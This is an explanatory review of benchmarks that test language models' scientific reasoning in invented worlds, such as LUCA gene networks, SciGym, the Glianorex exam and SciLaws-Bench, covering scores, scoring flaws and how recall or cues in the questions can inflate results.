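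ARIA, a British research funding agency, has tested current language models in five "parallel universes", one of them a chemistry world. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes worlds with about five hidden rules each, so the same experiments give different results there than on Earth. The model gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. It proposes hypotheses, chooses between them and runs the experiments in separate roles.

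GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. GPT-5.5's better result in chemistry than in physics may only mean that the chemistry rules were easier.

These scores are generous. Each is the best of three runs, so a model that solves a world in one run out of three on average would have about a 70% chance of a perfect score. Models could submit extra guesses without penalty, although partly correct rules earned no credit. Language models marked the answers, and humans checked many of them. Rowstron and Chadha keep the details of the worlds secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't judge whether the chemistry rules are coherent or how far they depart from real chemistry.

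Some written tests alter a small part of chemistry and leave the rest unchanged. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*. One, ChemIQ, assigns random values to the groups of atoms attached to a molecule and adds those values to get the molecule's score. If one group is worth 2 and another 5, a molecule with both scores 7. The model is given some scored molecules and has to predict the score of a new one. The invented rule determines every answer, but once the model has identified the groups, only arithmetic remains.

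In another study they describe, models predicted molecular weights well but did much worse after the researchers transformed the values with a nonlinear formula. In a third, researchers hid the names of properties and replaced characters in the text notation for molecules. They later acknowledged that these changes removed useful chemical information and made the task harder, so they couldn't attribute the whole drop in performance to blocked recall.

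To avoid that problem, Su and colleagues leave chemistry unchanged and hide only the molecule's identity. They show the model a related molecule, describe how to change it into the target and ask about the target's properties. To check comprehension, they asked four models to write out the target's structure. The models succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task.

The models were often misled when the researchers also told them the related molecule's property. In two tasks about whether a molecule has a particular biological activity, Claude Opus 4.8 was right every time the two molecules had the same property and wrong every time their properties differed, so it seems to have copied the property it was given. Copying could also succeed on a test with altered chemical rules, unless the test includes enough cases in which a small change to a molecule reverses the answer.

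## What have experiments on invented organisms found?

In tests on invented organisms, language models often repaired a fault without identifying it. Most of the evidence comes from LUCA, the generator of artificial gene networks, and its figures are provisional. In a November 2026 note, Gogleva and colleagues report that an internal review found errors in the simulation software that affect the results. They warn against relying on the results until they have corrected the software and repeated the evaluation. They plan to replace the paper with a revised version, which is worth checking for before citing the LUCA figures below.

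### How LUCA generates an organism

The organisms in the main tests have 20 genes, three outside signals and three observable traits with invented names such as "stress-index". Each gene has an activity level between 0 and 1. A program sorts the genes into four groups and connects them at random, more densely within groups than between them.

The program updates the activity of each gene, i, with this rule:

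s_i ← σ(β(Σ_j w_ij·s_j + c_i + b_i)) + ε_i

Here s_j is the activity of another gene, j, and w_ij is the strength of its effect on gene i, which is positive if j raises i's activity and negative if j lowers it. The program adds up these effects, the active signals (c_i) and the gene's own bias (b_i), then multiplies the total by β, which sets how sharply genes respond. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and ε_i adds a little random noise. The program repeats the update until the activity levels settle, then calculates the traits.

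The function σ flattens out near 0 and 1, so the effects of two changes don't simply add. Suppose a gene has two inputs, no signal, no bias and no noise, and β is 2. One input has activity 0.8 and strength 2, and the other has activity 0.6 and strength −1. The total is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the gene's activity is σ(2), or 0.88. Blocking the first input lowers this to 0.23, and blocking the second raises it to 0.96. If the two changes added, blocking both inputs would give an activity of 0.31, but the true value is 0.50. LUCA accepts a predicted trait only if it is within 0.10 of the true value, and the program chooses pairs of genes for which simple addition fails.

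The organisms come in three levels of difficulty. Easy organisms have 26 to 42 connections between genes, medium ones 58 to 75 and hard ones 87 to 121. Hard organisms also have sharper responses, more noise and five hidden genes, which influence the others but which the model can't block or boost.

In half of the tests, the organism has a fault. One gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is stuck on, and at least one trait is outside its healthy range. The program ensures that some single intervention can return an abnormal trait to its healthy range. The model gets 31 experiments, enough to block every gene once and run 11 more. The model must name the fault before it can test a rescue, and it can't change its answer afterwards.

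This order is meant to stop a model from trying rescues until one works and then guessing the fault from the result. It doesn't fully prevent this, because the earlier experiments also use the diseased organism. If a model blocks a gene and the abnormal trait returns to normal, it has already found a rescue, even if it hasn't identified the fault.

### Predictions in healthy organisms

Gogleva and colleagues tested seven language models and the three simple programs on 20 organisms in each of six conditions. In a healthy organism, the only task is to predict the effects of pairs of interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on easy organisms (99.2%), and DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest on medium ones (92.5%) and hard ones (64.2%).

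These scores are less impressive than they look, because many questions affect only one trait. The program that predicts the midpoint for every trait without running any experiments scored 66.7% on easy organisms, 63.3% on medium ones and 35.0% on hard ones. GPT-4o's 66.7% on medium organisms was therefore barely better than running no experiments. The program that has the true form of the equations scored 98.3% on medium organisms but only 55.0% on hard ones.

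Gogleva and colleagues also tested four of the models on medium organisms with up to 1,280 genes. When the organism had 640 genes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.6% and DeepSeek 91.7%, although Sonnet had tested 526 genes and DeepSeek only 16. The researchers take this as a sign that choosing experiments well matters more than exploring widely.

A simpler explanation may be that DeepSeek read each question and then tested the two genes named in it. The instructions tell models to save some experiments for the prediction questions. If DeepSeek had picked its 16 genes before seeing the questions, the chance that they included both genes in a given question would be about 1 in 1,700. A model that tests only the genes in the questions needs only a few experiments, however large the organism is.

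### Rescue without diagnosis

The table shows percentage scores for medium organisms with a fault. A diagnosis gets half marks if it names the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault. The rescue score is the share of abnormal traits that return to their healthy range.

| Model or program | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
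| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79.2 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Program with the true form of the equations | 93.3 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Program that adds single effects | 62.5 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Program that runs no experiments | 40.0 | 7.5 | 20.0 |

Every model scored higher on rescue than on diagnosis. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet rescued all 20 organisms but often named the wrong fault. The program that adds single effects blocked each gene once, and this mechanical search rescued 70% of the organisms but correctly diagnosed 10%.

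The best diagnosis score was about 7 times the worst, but the best prediction score was only 1.4 times the worst. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that prediction and diagnosis are distinct abilities. The program with the true form of the equations supports this, because it predicted better than any model but diagnosed worse than most. The two ratios are weaker evidence. Prediction scores can't spread as far, since a program that does nothing scores 40%. Diagnosis scores are also imprecise with only 20 organisms, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus's score runs from about 31% to 79%.

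The gap between rescue and diagnosis is convincing for the stronger models, but not for all seven. GPT-4o's rescue score was only 2.5 points above its diagnosis score. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, the follow-up study by the same four researchers, reports a rescue score of 15% for doing nothing, which is higher than GPT-4o's. Doing nothing can succeed because three of the 20 organisms have an abnormal trait so close to the healthy range that noise can push it inside. On hard organisms, GPT-5.1 scored higher on diagnosis (22.5%) than on rescue (15.8%).

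Both papers now use corrected rescue scores because a reviewer of the follow-up study noticed a flaw in the original scoring program. It counted all healthy traits, including those that had never been abnormal, so doing nothing to an organism with one abnormal trait out of three earned two thirds of the marks. Some of the corrected figures still differ between the papers. GPT-4o's rescue scores average about 15% over the three levels in the LUCA paper, but the follow-up study gives 61% over all 60 organisms. This may be because the LUCA paper counts sessions without a rescue attempt as zero and the follow-up study treats them differently.

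### A successful rescue based on a wrong diagnosis

In one session, Claude Opus rescued an organism despite diagnosing it wrongly. The organism was easy, and the model learned at the start which trait was abnormal. It first blocked the genes in four groups of five. Blocking two of the groups affected the abnormal trait, so it moved on to single genes. After 21 experiments, it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high.

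Opus then blocked G012, and all three traits returned to their healthy ranges. The real fault was that G018 was stuck low, so Opus got full marks for the rescue but none for the diagnosis. This could happen if, for example, G018 normally lowers a trait and G012 raises it. With G018 stuck low, the trait would be too high, and blocking G012 would bring it down without repairing G018.

Boosting a gene can help distinguish the two explanations. If G012 were stuck high, boosting it would change little, because its activity would already be near the maximum. If it were working normally, boosting it would usually push the trait further from the healthy range. Blocking it lowers the trait in both cases, so returning the trait to the healthy range this way is poor evidence that G012 is stuck high.

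### Why the evidence did not lead to the right diagnosis

The follow-up study examines 420 sessions, one for each of the seven models on each of 60 diseased organisms, to find the cause of the wrong diagnoses. Its scores on medium organisms are the same as the LUCA paper's, so the warning about the software probably applies to these results too.

The researchers first checked whether the organisms could be diagnosed. They simulated every possible fault and kept those that would produce nearly the same traits as the real one. In 14 organisms, no other fault fit. In 39, other faults fit, but further experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, the available experiments could not identify the real fault. The models' diagnoses were right 31% of the time in the first group, 30% in the second and 12% in the third. Missing evidence therefore explains few of the failures, and the models did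 no better when only one fault fit the initial traits.

The models usually found useful evidence too. In 91% of the relevant sessions, they ran an experiment whose result would differ noticeably between the real fault and a competing one, yet the diagnosis was right only 30% of the time. Reaching 91% doesn't require skill, because on average about 12 of the 63 possible interventions could separate the real fault from a competitor, and a dozen random choices would include at least one of them more than 90% of the time. For some organisms, no single experiment could rule out all the competing faults, so a model could have obtained useful evidence and still had more than one candidate left.

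Models sometimes ran the right test and drew the wrong conclusion. A signal that is stuck on can look like a gene that is stuck high, but activating the suspected signal can tell them apart, because this should have no further effect if the signal is already on. Gogleva and colleagues report that models ran this test before their diagnosis in 36 of the 56 sessions with a stuck signal. Only one of the 56 diagnoses received any marks, and it received half. In another session, a model blamed gene G008 and could no longer change its answer when it ran an experiment in which a trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 its diagnosis implied.

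Models tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions, for example by blocking and boosting the same gene, much more often in successful sessions than in unsuccessful ones. This may be a result of good reasoning as well as a cause of it, because a model that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it again. Testing more genes in both directions isn't enough. Opus tested a smaller share of its targets in both directions than any other model and still made the most correct diagnoses.

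### Three probes of the reasoning

The researchers then gave the models separate questions, or probes, to find which step fails. The first probe gives two possible faults, the result each predicts for one experiment, and the observed result. For example, if the two faults predict 0.8 and 0.6 and the observed value is 0.61, the evidence favours the second. Six models answered all 69 of these questions correctly, and DeepSeek answered 97% correctly.

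The models could interpret clear evidence, but they did much worse on 43 questions where the two faults predicted almost the same result. The right answer was that the evidence didn't decide between the faults, but the models said so only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise usually chose one fault.

The second probe tells the model which fault it currently believes in and asks whether to keep or change that belief. Given clear evidence against the belief, the models changed it at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek kept a correct belief 74% of the time, and the other models did so at least 94% of the time. A general reluctance to change beliefs is therefore unlikely to explain the wrong diagnoses.

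The third probe gives the model the full record of a real investigation, typically 22 experiments long, and asks it to identify the fault. One version names two possible faults and lists the results each predicts for every experiment, another names the two faults without the predictions, and the third names no faults. The table shows the percentage of 43 organisms that each model diagnosed correctly, alongside its result in its own sessions on the same organisms.

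| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | No faults named | Own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

When given the predictions, the models found the decisive results even in a long record, but several did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when they had to work without them. The researchers conclude that the models fail to work out what each possible fault implies. To predict what boosting G007 would do if G018 were stuck low, a model has to infer from the experiments how both genes affect the traits, because it isn't told the connections.

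This explanation fits most of the results, but Qwen's scores are hard to explain. Qwen found the fault 77% of the time when it could name any gene or signal, but only 53% when it had to choose between two, one of which was correct. A model that can find the right answer among dozens should do at least as well with two. The plausible alternative may have misled it, or part of the difference may be chance. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work out predictions for 22 experiments, so models might do better with a higher limit.

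The last two columns suggest that poor experiments were part of the problem for the weaker models. Nearly all the records came from Opus's sessions. Opus and Sonnet did about as well with these records as in their own sessions, but GPT-4o rose from 9% to 37%, DeepSeek from 16% to 51% and Qwen from 26% to 77%. The study with moving particles had left open whether weaker models choose experiments badly or learn little from any experiment. In LUCA, at least, they could learn from better ones. Some of the gain may have come from the fact that answering one question about a finished record is simpler than running an investigation and keeping track of the results.

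### Did the models use what they know about real biology?

Gogleva and colleagues ran two control experiments to see whether knowledge of real biology affected the scores. The first was the 320-session comparison of invented gene names with real ones, which were 50 human gene names such as TP53 and BRCA1. It also compared the usual instruction, that biological knowledge is irrelevant, with one that allowed the model to use it. The researchers tested Opus and DeepSeek on every combination of names and instructions, using medium organisms with 20 genes and hard ones with 30.

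Changing the names shifted the average score by at most 5.8 percentage points, with no measurable effect in any of the eight comparisons. The instruction made a nominally significant difference in one of eight cases, which could easily be chance. In that case, DeepSeek's scores on hard organisms with real names differed by about 13 points.

The second control reversed every sign in the organism. Genes that had raised another gene's activity now lowered it, and the biases, the signals and the genes' effects on the traits also changed sign. The connections and their strengths stayed the same. Six of the seven models predicted traits in 20 medium organisms and their reversed versions. The seventh, Qwen, completed only 16 pairs because of technical errors.

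If the models relied on expectations from real gene networks, their scores should have been lower on the reversed organisms. For six models, the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o instead scored 7.5 points higher on the reversed organisms (P = 0.017). Even if reversing the signs has no effect, seven independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one P value that low.

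The reversal may not contradict much of the models' prior knowledge. A name like G007 doesn't indicate whether the gene raises or lowers another gene's activity, and real networks contain both kinds of effect. In the medium organisms, 30% of the connections lower activity before the reversal, and about 70% do afterward. A model biased toward predicting increases would be at a disadvantage, but for a model with no bias either way, the reversed network would be just another random network.

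Both controls were also too small to rule out some effects. Gogleva and colleagues say their confidence intervals for the reversed organisms allow differences of roughly 15 percentage points in either direction. Neither control included organisms with a fault, so they don't show whether knowledge of real biology affects diagnosis, where the models had the most trouble.

### SciGym and Alien Biology

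SciGym starts from models of real biological systems instead of random networks. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, took 350 published mathematical models of processes such as cell signalling and metabolism. They deleted the reactions, replaced the names with four-character codes and asked language models to recover the missing reactions. The language model is given data on how the amount of every substance changes over time. It has up to 20 rounds in which it can change the starting amounts, run the system again and write programs to analyse the results.

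Duan and colleagues presented SciGym at NeurIPS 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the 137 systems with fewer than ten reactions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. About 38% of the reactions it proposed had the right starting substances and products, and it found 32% of the real reactions. When a match also required the right modifiers, these figures fell to 21% and 17%.

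A modifier, such as a catalyst, changes the speed of a reaction without being used up. Models found links between a reaction's starting substances and products far more often than links involving modifiers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found 43.5% of the links between starting substances and products, but only 4.2% of those between starting substances and modifiers. GPT-4.1 found no links to modifiers.

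Modifiers are hard to find because a single experiment may not reveal them. A reaction uses up its starting substances but leaves the amount of a modifier unchanged. To detect a modifier, a model has to change the modifier's starting amount and check whether the reaction speeds up or slows down. As with faults in LUCA, this means comparing what different explanations predict for the same experiment.

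All six models did better with experiments than without them, so they did learn from them. But their errors grew as the systems became more complex. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the error in predicting how the amounts change rose from about 0.1 in systems with two reactions to 0.55 in systems with ten, where 0 is perfect. Errors also grew when the researchers changed the starting amounts after a model had submitted its answer, so some answers fitted the experiments better than they described the system.

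A low score in SciGym doesn't always mean poor reasoning, since changing the starting amounts can't reveal every reaction in every system. The test is easier than laboratory work in some ways, because the simulated measurements contain no noise, no substance is hidden, and the scoring doesn't check the equations for reaction speeds. Duan and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to real settings.

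*Alien Biology* would cover much more of biology than LUCA or SciGym, but it has no published model scores. It proposes worlds in which molecules make up the parts of cells, cells make up organisms, and organisms share an ecosystem. Tasks include predicting who will catch a disease, controlling growth and designing a new organism. The tester could choose how much background to provide, from a bare list of names to a detailed description of each part.

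According to the proposal, current AI systems will fail when a task requires them to develop new concepts and then use those concepts to develop further ones. LUCA can't test this prediction well, because it has only genes and traits, and its networks settle into a steady state. On the project's website, Oblinger (2025) describes a simulator with diseases, diagnostic tasks and simple programs for comparison, but reports no results.

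The results from LUCA suggest that a cure task meant to measure understanding needs a separate score for the diagnosis. In the disease-curing task that *Alien Biology* proposes as an example, the score depends on whether the treatment restores the organism's health. Opus would have got full marks on such a task in the session where it blocked G012, even though G018 was at fault.

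## Does an invented world shut out recall?

An invented world stops a model from recalling the answer, but the model may still recall the form of the answer, a method for finding it or the habits of people who write tests. If the exponent in the law of gravity is changed to 1.5, for example, the model can still remember the form of the law, in which the force depends on two masses and a power of the distance. It can also remember a method, such as doubling the distance and comparing the forces. And it may have learned that test writers usually change one number in a famous law and leave the rest alone.

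A model may remember how to solve a problem even if it has never seen the answer. A planet normally moves from its closest point to the Sun to its farthest in half a turn, or 180 degrees. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, a planet on a nearly circular orbit would need only about 147 degrees. Very little text is likely to contain that number, but mechanics textbooks give the general formula, 180/√(3 − n) for an exponent of n, and a model that remembers it only has to substitute 1.5 for n.

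Scientists use remembered methods all the time, so a test of scientific reasoning need not exclude them. Remembered forms of laws are harder to judge, because they help only when the new law resembles an old one. Knowledge of test writers' habits is useless outside tests, so designers have the most reason to block its use.

### Translating the task back

A model can sometimes turn an altered task back into the familiar one, solve that and translate the answer. Wu and colleagues distinguish superficial alterations, which allow this, from alterations that change how the task works. The alterations in their logic questions are superficial, since a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs", and they found no good way to forbid this.

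The altered version of Python, which counts positions from 1 instead of 0, is harder to translate. Subtracting 1 from every position and then following the ordinary rules works for text, where item 4 of "qrstu" is now t instead of u. But Python dictionaries look up values by label instead of by position, and the label 4 is still 4 under the new rule, so a model that subtracts 1 everywhere gets dictionary lookups wrong.

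Base-9 addition can also be translated into a familiar task, although Wu and colleagues count it among the deeper alterations. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, a model can convert them to 25 and 56 in base 10, add these to get 81, and convert the result back to 100. The addition is ordinary, but each conversion requires the base-9 rule. A correct answer therefore shows that the model understood the rule, which changing a word back does not show.

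A designer can look for the simplest translation and include questions on which it fails, as the dictionaries do. In the world with altered gravity, the designer could ask for the path of an orbit. When gravity's exponent is 1.5, an orbit generally doesn't close into an ellipse, so a model can't get its path by relabelling a real orbit. Forbidding a translation works only if the tester can see it being used, as with a rotation command in a drawing program.

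### Keeping the shape of the known law

Many altered laws keep most of the original law. Those in NewtonBench, for example, differ from real laws by an operator or a number. A model that assumes the rest of the law is unchanged can skip most of the work. If it assumes that the force is the product of two masses divided by a power of the distance, it needs only two measurements to find the exponent. Otherwise, it also has to find out whether both masses matter, whether their effects multiply, and whether anything else, such as speed or time, affects the force.

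The same assumption misleads a model when the shape of the law has changed, as when the models in *DiscoverPhysics* assumed that all particles exert equal forces. To detect this, a designer can change only a number in some worlds and the whole shape of the law in others, without telling the model which is which. A model that relies on the old shape will do well only in the worlds that keep it. Designers can also score the familiar part of a law separately from the new part, as Huang and colleagues do.

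### Clues in the wording of a question

Multiple-choice questions can give away the answer even when nobody could know the subject. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested this with an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions about it in the style of American medical exams. They produced 488 four-option questions in total and translated them into French.

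Fourteen language models took the test without seeing the textbooks. Since the organ doesn't exist, a model with no clues should score about 25%, but the average was 63.8%. Two physicians each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%. They reported that the questions relied on fictional terms and that they had to guess.

If a model identified some answers from clues and guessed the rest, a score of 63.8% means it identified about 52% of them, because 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.64. Model size sometimes made little difference, and the Yi model with 9 billion parameters scored almost the same as the version with 34 billion. Models with extra medical training beat the models they were built from in English but not in French. Medical knowledge should help in both languages, so the advantage may have come from familiarity with the wording of English exam questions.

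To find the source of the clues, Griot and colleagues ran further tests on the model DeepSeek-V3. In one, they showed it only the four options, without the question. They also compared the length of its chosen option with the lengths of the others, and read some of its written reasoning. They concluded that models often relied on superficial cues, test-taking strategies and made-up facts.

The test probably exaggerates how many clues an ordinary exam contains, because language models wrote the questions. Other language models may favour the correct option simply because a similar model worded it. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions to guard against this, but the two may use similar phrasing. The physicians' scores are also limited evidence, because only two physicians took the test and people who had practised spotting clues might do better.

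A score well above chance on unanswerable questions makes any multiple-choice test of an invented world hard to trust without a control. The easiest control is to run the test once without the information needed to answer it and report that score too. A stronger one is to write two versions of the invented world in which the same question, with the same options, has different answers. A model that relies only on the wording of the question and options will choose the same option both times, so it can be right at most once.

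Asking for a number removes the answer options, but a safe guess can still score well, as the midpoint predictions did in LUCA. The tester should report the best guess's score for these questions too.

### Invented creatures that resemble Earth's

People who invent a world tend to reuse parts of their own. In a 1994 study, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine an animal from another planet. Most of their creatures had features typical of Earth animals, such as legs, matching left and right sides and a central nervous system. This was true of professional science-fiction writers as well as college students. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) adapted Ward's study for language models.

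Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked ten language models to describe alien creatures. Three other models judged each description on ten features, including symmetry, movement, reproduction and metabolism. A feature counts as a departure only if it is different in kind, so rolling counts but walking on six legs does not. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, invented the "lanternback", an animal the size of a small horse with six jointed legs and glowing plates along its back. It scored 2.67 out of 10.

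Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. These are the average scores for six of the models on three of the prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "As different from any Earth creature as possible" | Planet with ten times Earth's gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.74 | 3.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 9.19 | 4.18 |
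| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 9.61 | 2.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 | 0.34 |

With the plain request, most models kept more than half of the Earth-like features. They were able to leave them out, since every model scored at least 8.68 when the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible. A strange planet didn't have the same effect. When the planet had high gravity, every model scored 4.18 or lower, perhaps because strong legs and a low body are the obvious solution.

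The researchers also gave the plain request to 100 people recruited online, who averaged 1.93, lower than any of the models. Longer descriptions tend to score higher because any feature left out counts as Earth-like, and paid participants have a reason to finish quickly. The lower average therefore doesn't show that people are less imaginative than the models.

A high score doesn't show that a model invented anything either. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out that the models have probably read decades of science fiction, and perhaps Ward's study too. One of Ministral's creatures, a glowing, half-transparent flier that lives in floating crystal caverns, scored 6.00. It is unlike any animal on Earth, but it wouldn't surprise many readers of science fiction.

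*AlienBench* measures how models invent creatures, not how they answer questions about them. It matters for fictional-world tasks because a person or a language model often writes the world. The Glianorex, an invented organ, has hormones, receptors and diseases like a real one. If GPT-6 Astra wrote an organism in response to the plain request, a test-taker who always guessed the Earth-like option could get up to seven of its ten features right without reading the description.

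Asking for creatures as different from Earth's as possible doesn't solve this problem. Astra's creatures then differ from Earth's on an average of 9.6 of the ten features, so a test-taker who always chose the strange option would be right almost every time. It is better to choose each feature at random from a list that includes the Earth-like version. LUCA does something similar with its random wiring.

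### Measuring what memory contributes

One way to measure how much memory contributes is to vary how much the model is told. PhysGym, an interactive physics test that Huang and colleagues cite, lets the tester control this. A tester might say in one run that the variables are the length and period of a pendulum, and in another call them x and y. A lower score in the second run could have two causes, because the names may help the model recall a formula but also carry information that any scientist would use, such as the fact that a length can't be negative or be added to a time. The chemists who hid the names of molecular properties had the same difficulty interpreting their results.

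Huang and colleagues avoid this by measuring recall separately. Their collection, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines, each with at least one published formula and public data. The recall test described earlier, in which fourteen models wrote formulas without seeing any data, divides the problems into three groups:

- **Recalled by all fourteen models:** 11 problems, including the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration.
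- **Recalled by some models:** 61 problems.
- **Recalled by no model:** 46 problems.

Newer models did not always recall more of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most (44.1%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (15.3%), but GPT-6 recalled 33.9%, slightly less than the older GPT-5.5. These formulas are less familiar than those in textbooks. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 28.3% of them, compared with 58.8% of the equations in AI Feynman, an older collection based on textbook physics.

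The models then looked for an altered version of each formula. Several AI agents propose changes to a published formula, and a judge selects a variant that is simple and scientifically plausible. In one problem, the published formula predicts how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground, and the altered law adds a term for the energy that the waves lose as they travel. A simulator applies the altered law, with constants and random errors based on the real data. The model starts with no data and can request up to ten batches of measurements. It gets half marks for finding the published form, three quarters for also finding most of the added terms, and full marks for the whole law.

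When all the models had recalled a law's published form beforehand, they found at least that form in 92% of cases, compared with 61% when none had. But they found the full altered law in only 12% to 13% of cases in each group. Memory therefore seems to supply the starting form but not the new term. With the Beer–Lambert law, for example, all fourteen models found only the published form.

A new term in a familiar law can be hard to detect, as a made-up example shows. In the real Beer–Lambert law, absorbance is proportional to concentration. Suppose an altered law divides the result by 1 + 0.1c, where c is the concentration. When c is 0.1, the two laws differ by only 1%, which measurement errors can easily hide. When c is 5, the altered result is a third lower. A model that recognises the familiar law in its first measurements may therefore not test high concentrations.

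Recognition may make models stop too early, but the evidence is slight. Of the attempts that reached the published form, about 14% went on to the full law in the group that every model had recalled (12.5 ÷ 92), compared with about 20% in the group that no model had recalled (12.5 ÷ 61). However, attempts that found an unfamiliar formula from data probably came more often from stronger models or easier problems, which would produce the same pattern.

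Results varied far more between models than between groups. GPT-4o-mini never found a full altered law, while GPT-6 found 42% of them. GPT-6 found 39% of those in the group where no model had recalled the published formula, which is the study's best evidence that a model can do more than adjust a formula it remembers.

The comparison between groups calls for caution. The group that all the models recalled has only 11 problems, so its figure of 12% to 13% is imprecise. Some of those formulas are also simple power laws, which would be easy to find from data even without memory. The language model that marked the answers gave exactly the same mark as human experts only two thirds of the time, although it was almost never more than one level away. A model could also recall a plausible new term from other formulas. For example, seismologists already include energy loss in other formulas for ground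 shaking.

The other half of SciLaws-Bench gives the models real data and asks for a formula that predicts new data better than the best published one. On average, they clearly beat the published formula on 36% of the problems where no model had recalled it, but on only 12% where all of them had. On the well-known problems, they most often matched it. GPT-5.5, for example, recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies over the Earth's surface, and its answer predicted no better than that formula. Models may stop at the formula they recall, but a well-known formula may also be harder to improve on.

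A designer who alters published laws can run the same recall check on every model and report the score for the new term separately. Printing the published formula in the prompt would also be a useful control. Every model would then start with the same formula, whether or not it remembered it, and differences in the final scores would mostly reflect how well each model found the new term.

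## Does skill in an invented world carry over to real science?

Some of the skill probably carries over, because experienced scientists use many of the same methods outside their own field. But they also rely on knowledge of their field, which an invented world deliberately leaves out. AI models that do well on tasks with altered laws also tend to do well on real scientific data. This is the closest evidence for AI models, but it could simply mean that some models are better at most things.

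Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test with an altered law of gravity may be designed to measure scientific reasoning, but if models fail it mainly because their programs crash, it measures programming. A tester could support the test's validity by showing that good scientists score higher than other people, or that scores correlate more strongly with other measures of scientific reasoning than with measures of programming.

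Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the real task. To establish it, a tester must measure how the same people or models perform both on the test and in real research. A programming test might predict which models will be useful to a laboratory without measuring scientific reasoning. Conversely, a good test of reasoning might predict little if most projects fail for practical reasons, such as unreliable equipment.

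### Artificial universes for people

Psychologists built invented worlds long before anyone tested language models in them. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, point out that most research on scientific reasoning had studied students working on artificial problems, as Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney did in 1977, rather than scientists working on scientific tasks.

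In 1978, the same three psychologists created an artificial universe. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes it as a computer display of nine screens containing 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightness. Participants could fire a particle from any point in any direction and had to discover the rules of its motion. Invisible boundaries around two thirds of the objects deflected the particles. According to Psychology Wiki, nobody worked out the rules in what appears to be the same study.

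Mynatt and colleagues had taught half the participants to try to disprove their own ideas, but most people still looked for evidence that supported their ideas. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis after a contradictory result ended up further from the rules than when they started. The researchers suggested that people may need some theory, even a wrong one, before they can find any regularities.

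Garavan and colleagues later gave 20 students of science, mathematics or computing a larger universe with 55 objects. The students who were told to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove them did significantly worse than the others.

These results matter for tests that grade a model's method as well as its answer. *DiscoverPhysics* cites an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because of a contradictory result in only 26%, even when they reached the right answer. However, a low rate of revision is not enough to show poor reasoning, because people in the artificial universe didn't benefit from giving up their ideas quickly.

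How a task is presented can also change scores, even when its logic stays the same. In a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule, and they propose other sets of three to find it. The rule is any three increasing numbers. Most people test sets that fit their first idea, such as numbers that go up by two, and confidently announce the wrong rule. Later researchers labelled the sets "DAX" and "MED" instead of right and wrong, and asked people to find the rule for each label. In one study described by Garavan and colleagues, 88% of people solved this version, compared with 21% of a control group.

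Scientists don't always do better than other people on reasoning problems. Garavan and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which 30 scientists with doctorates reasoned no better than 15 Protestant ministers. In a 1983 study, nearly half of 72 scientists failed to recognise the basic logical rule that a theory is false if a result it predicts doesn't occur. Either these problems don't test the skills that make people good at science, or scientists owe their success to something other than reasoning. The comparison with ministers was small, though, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

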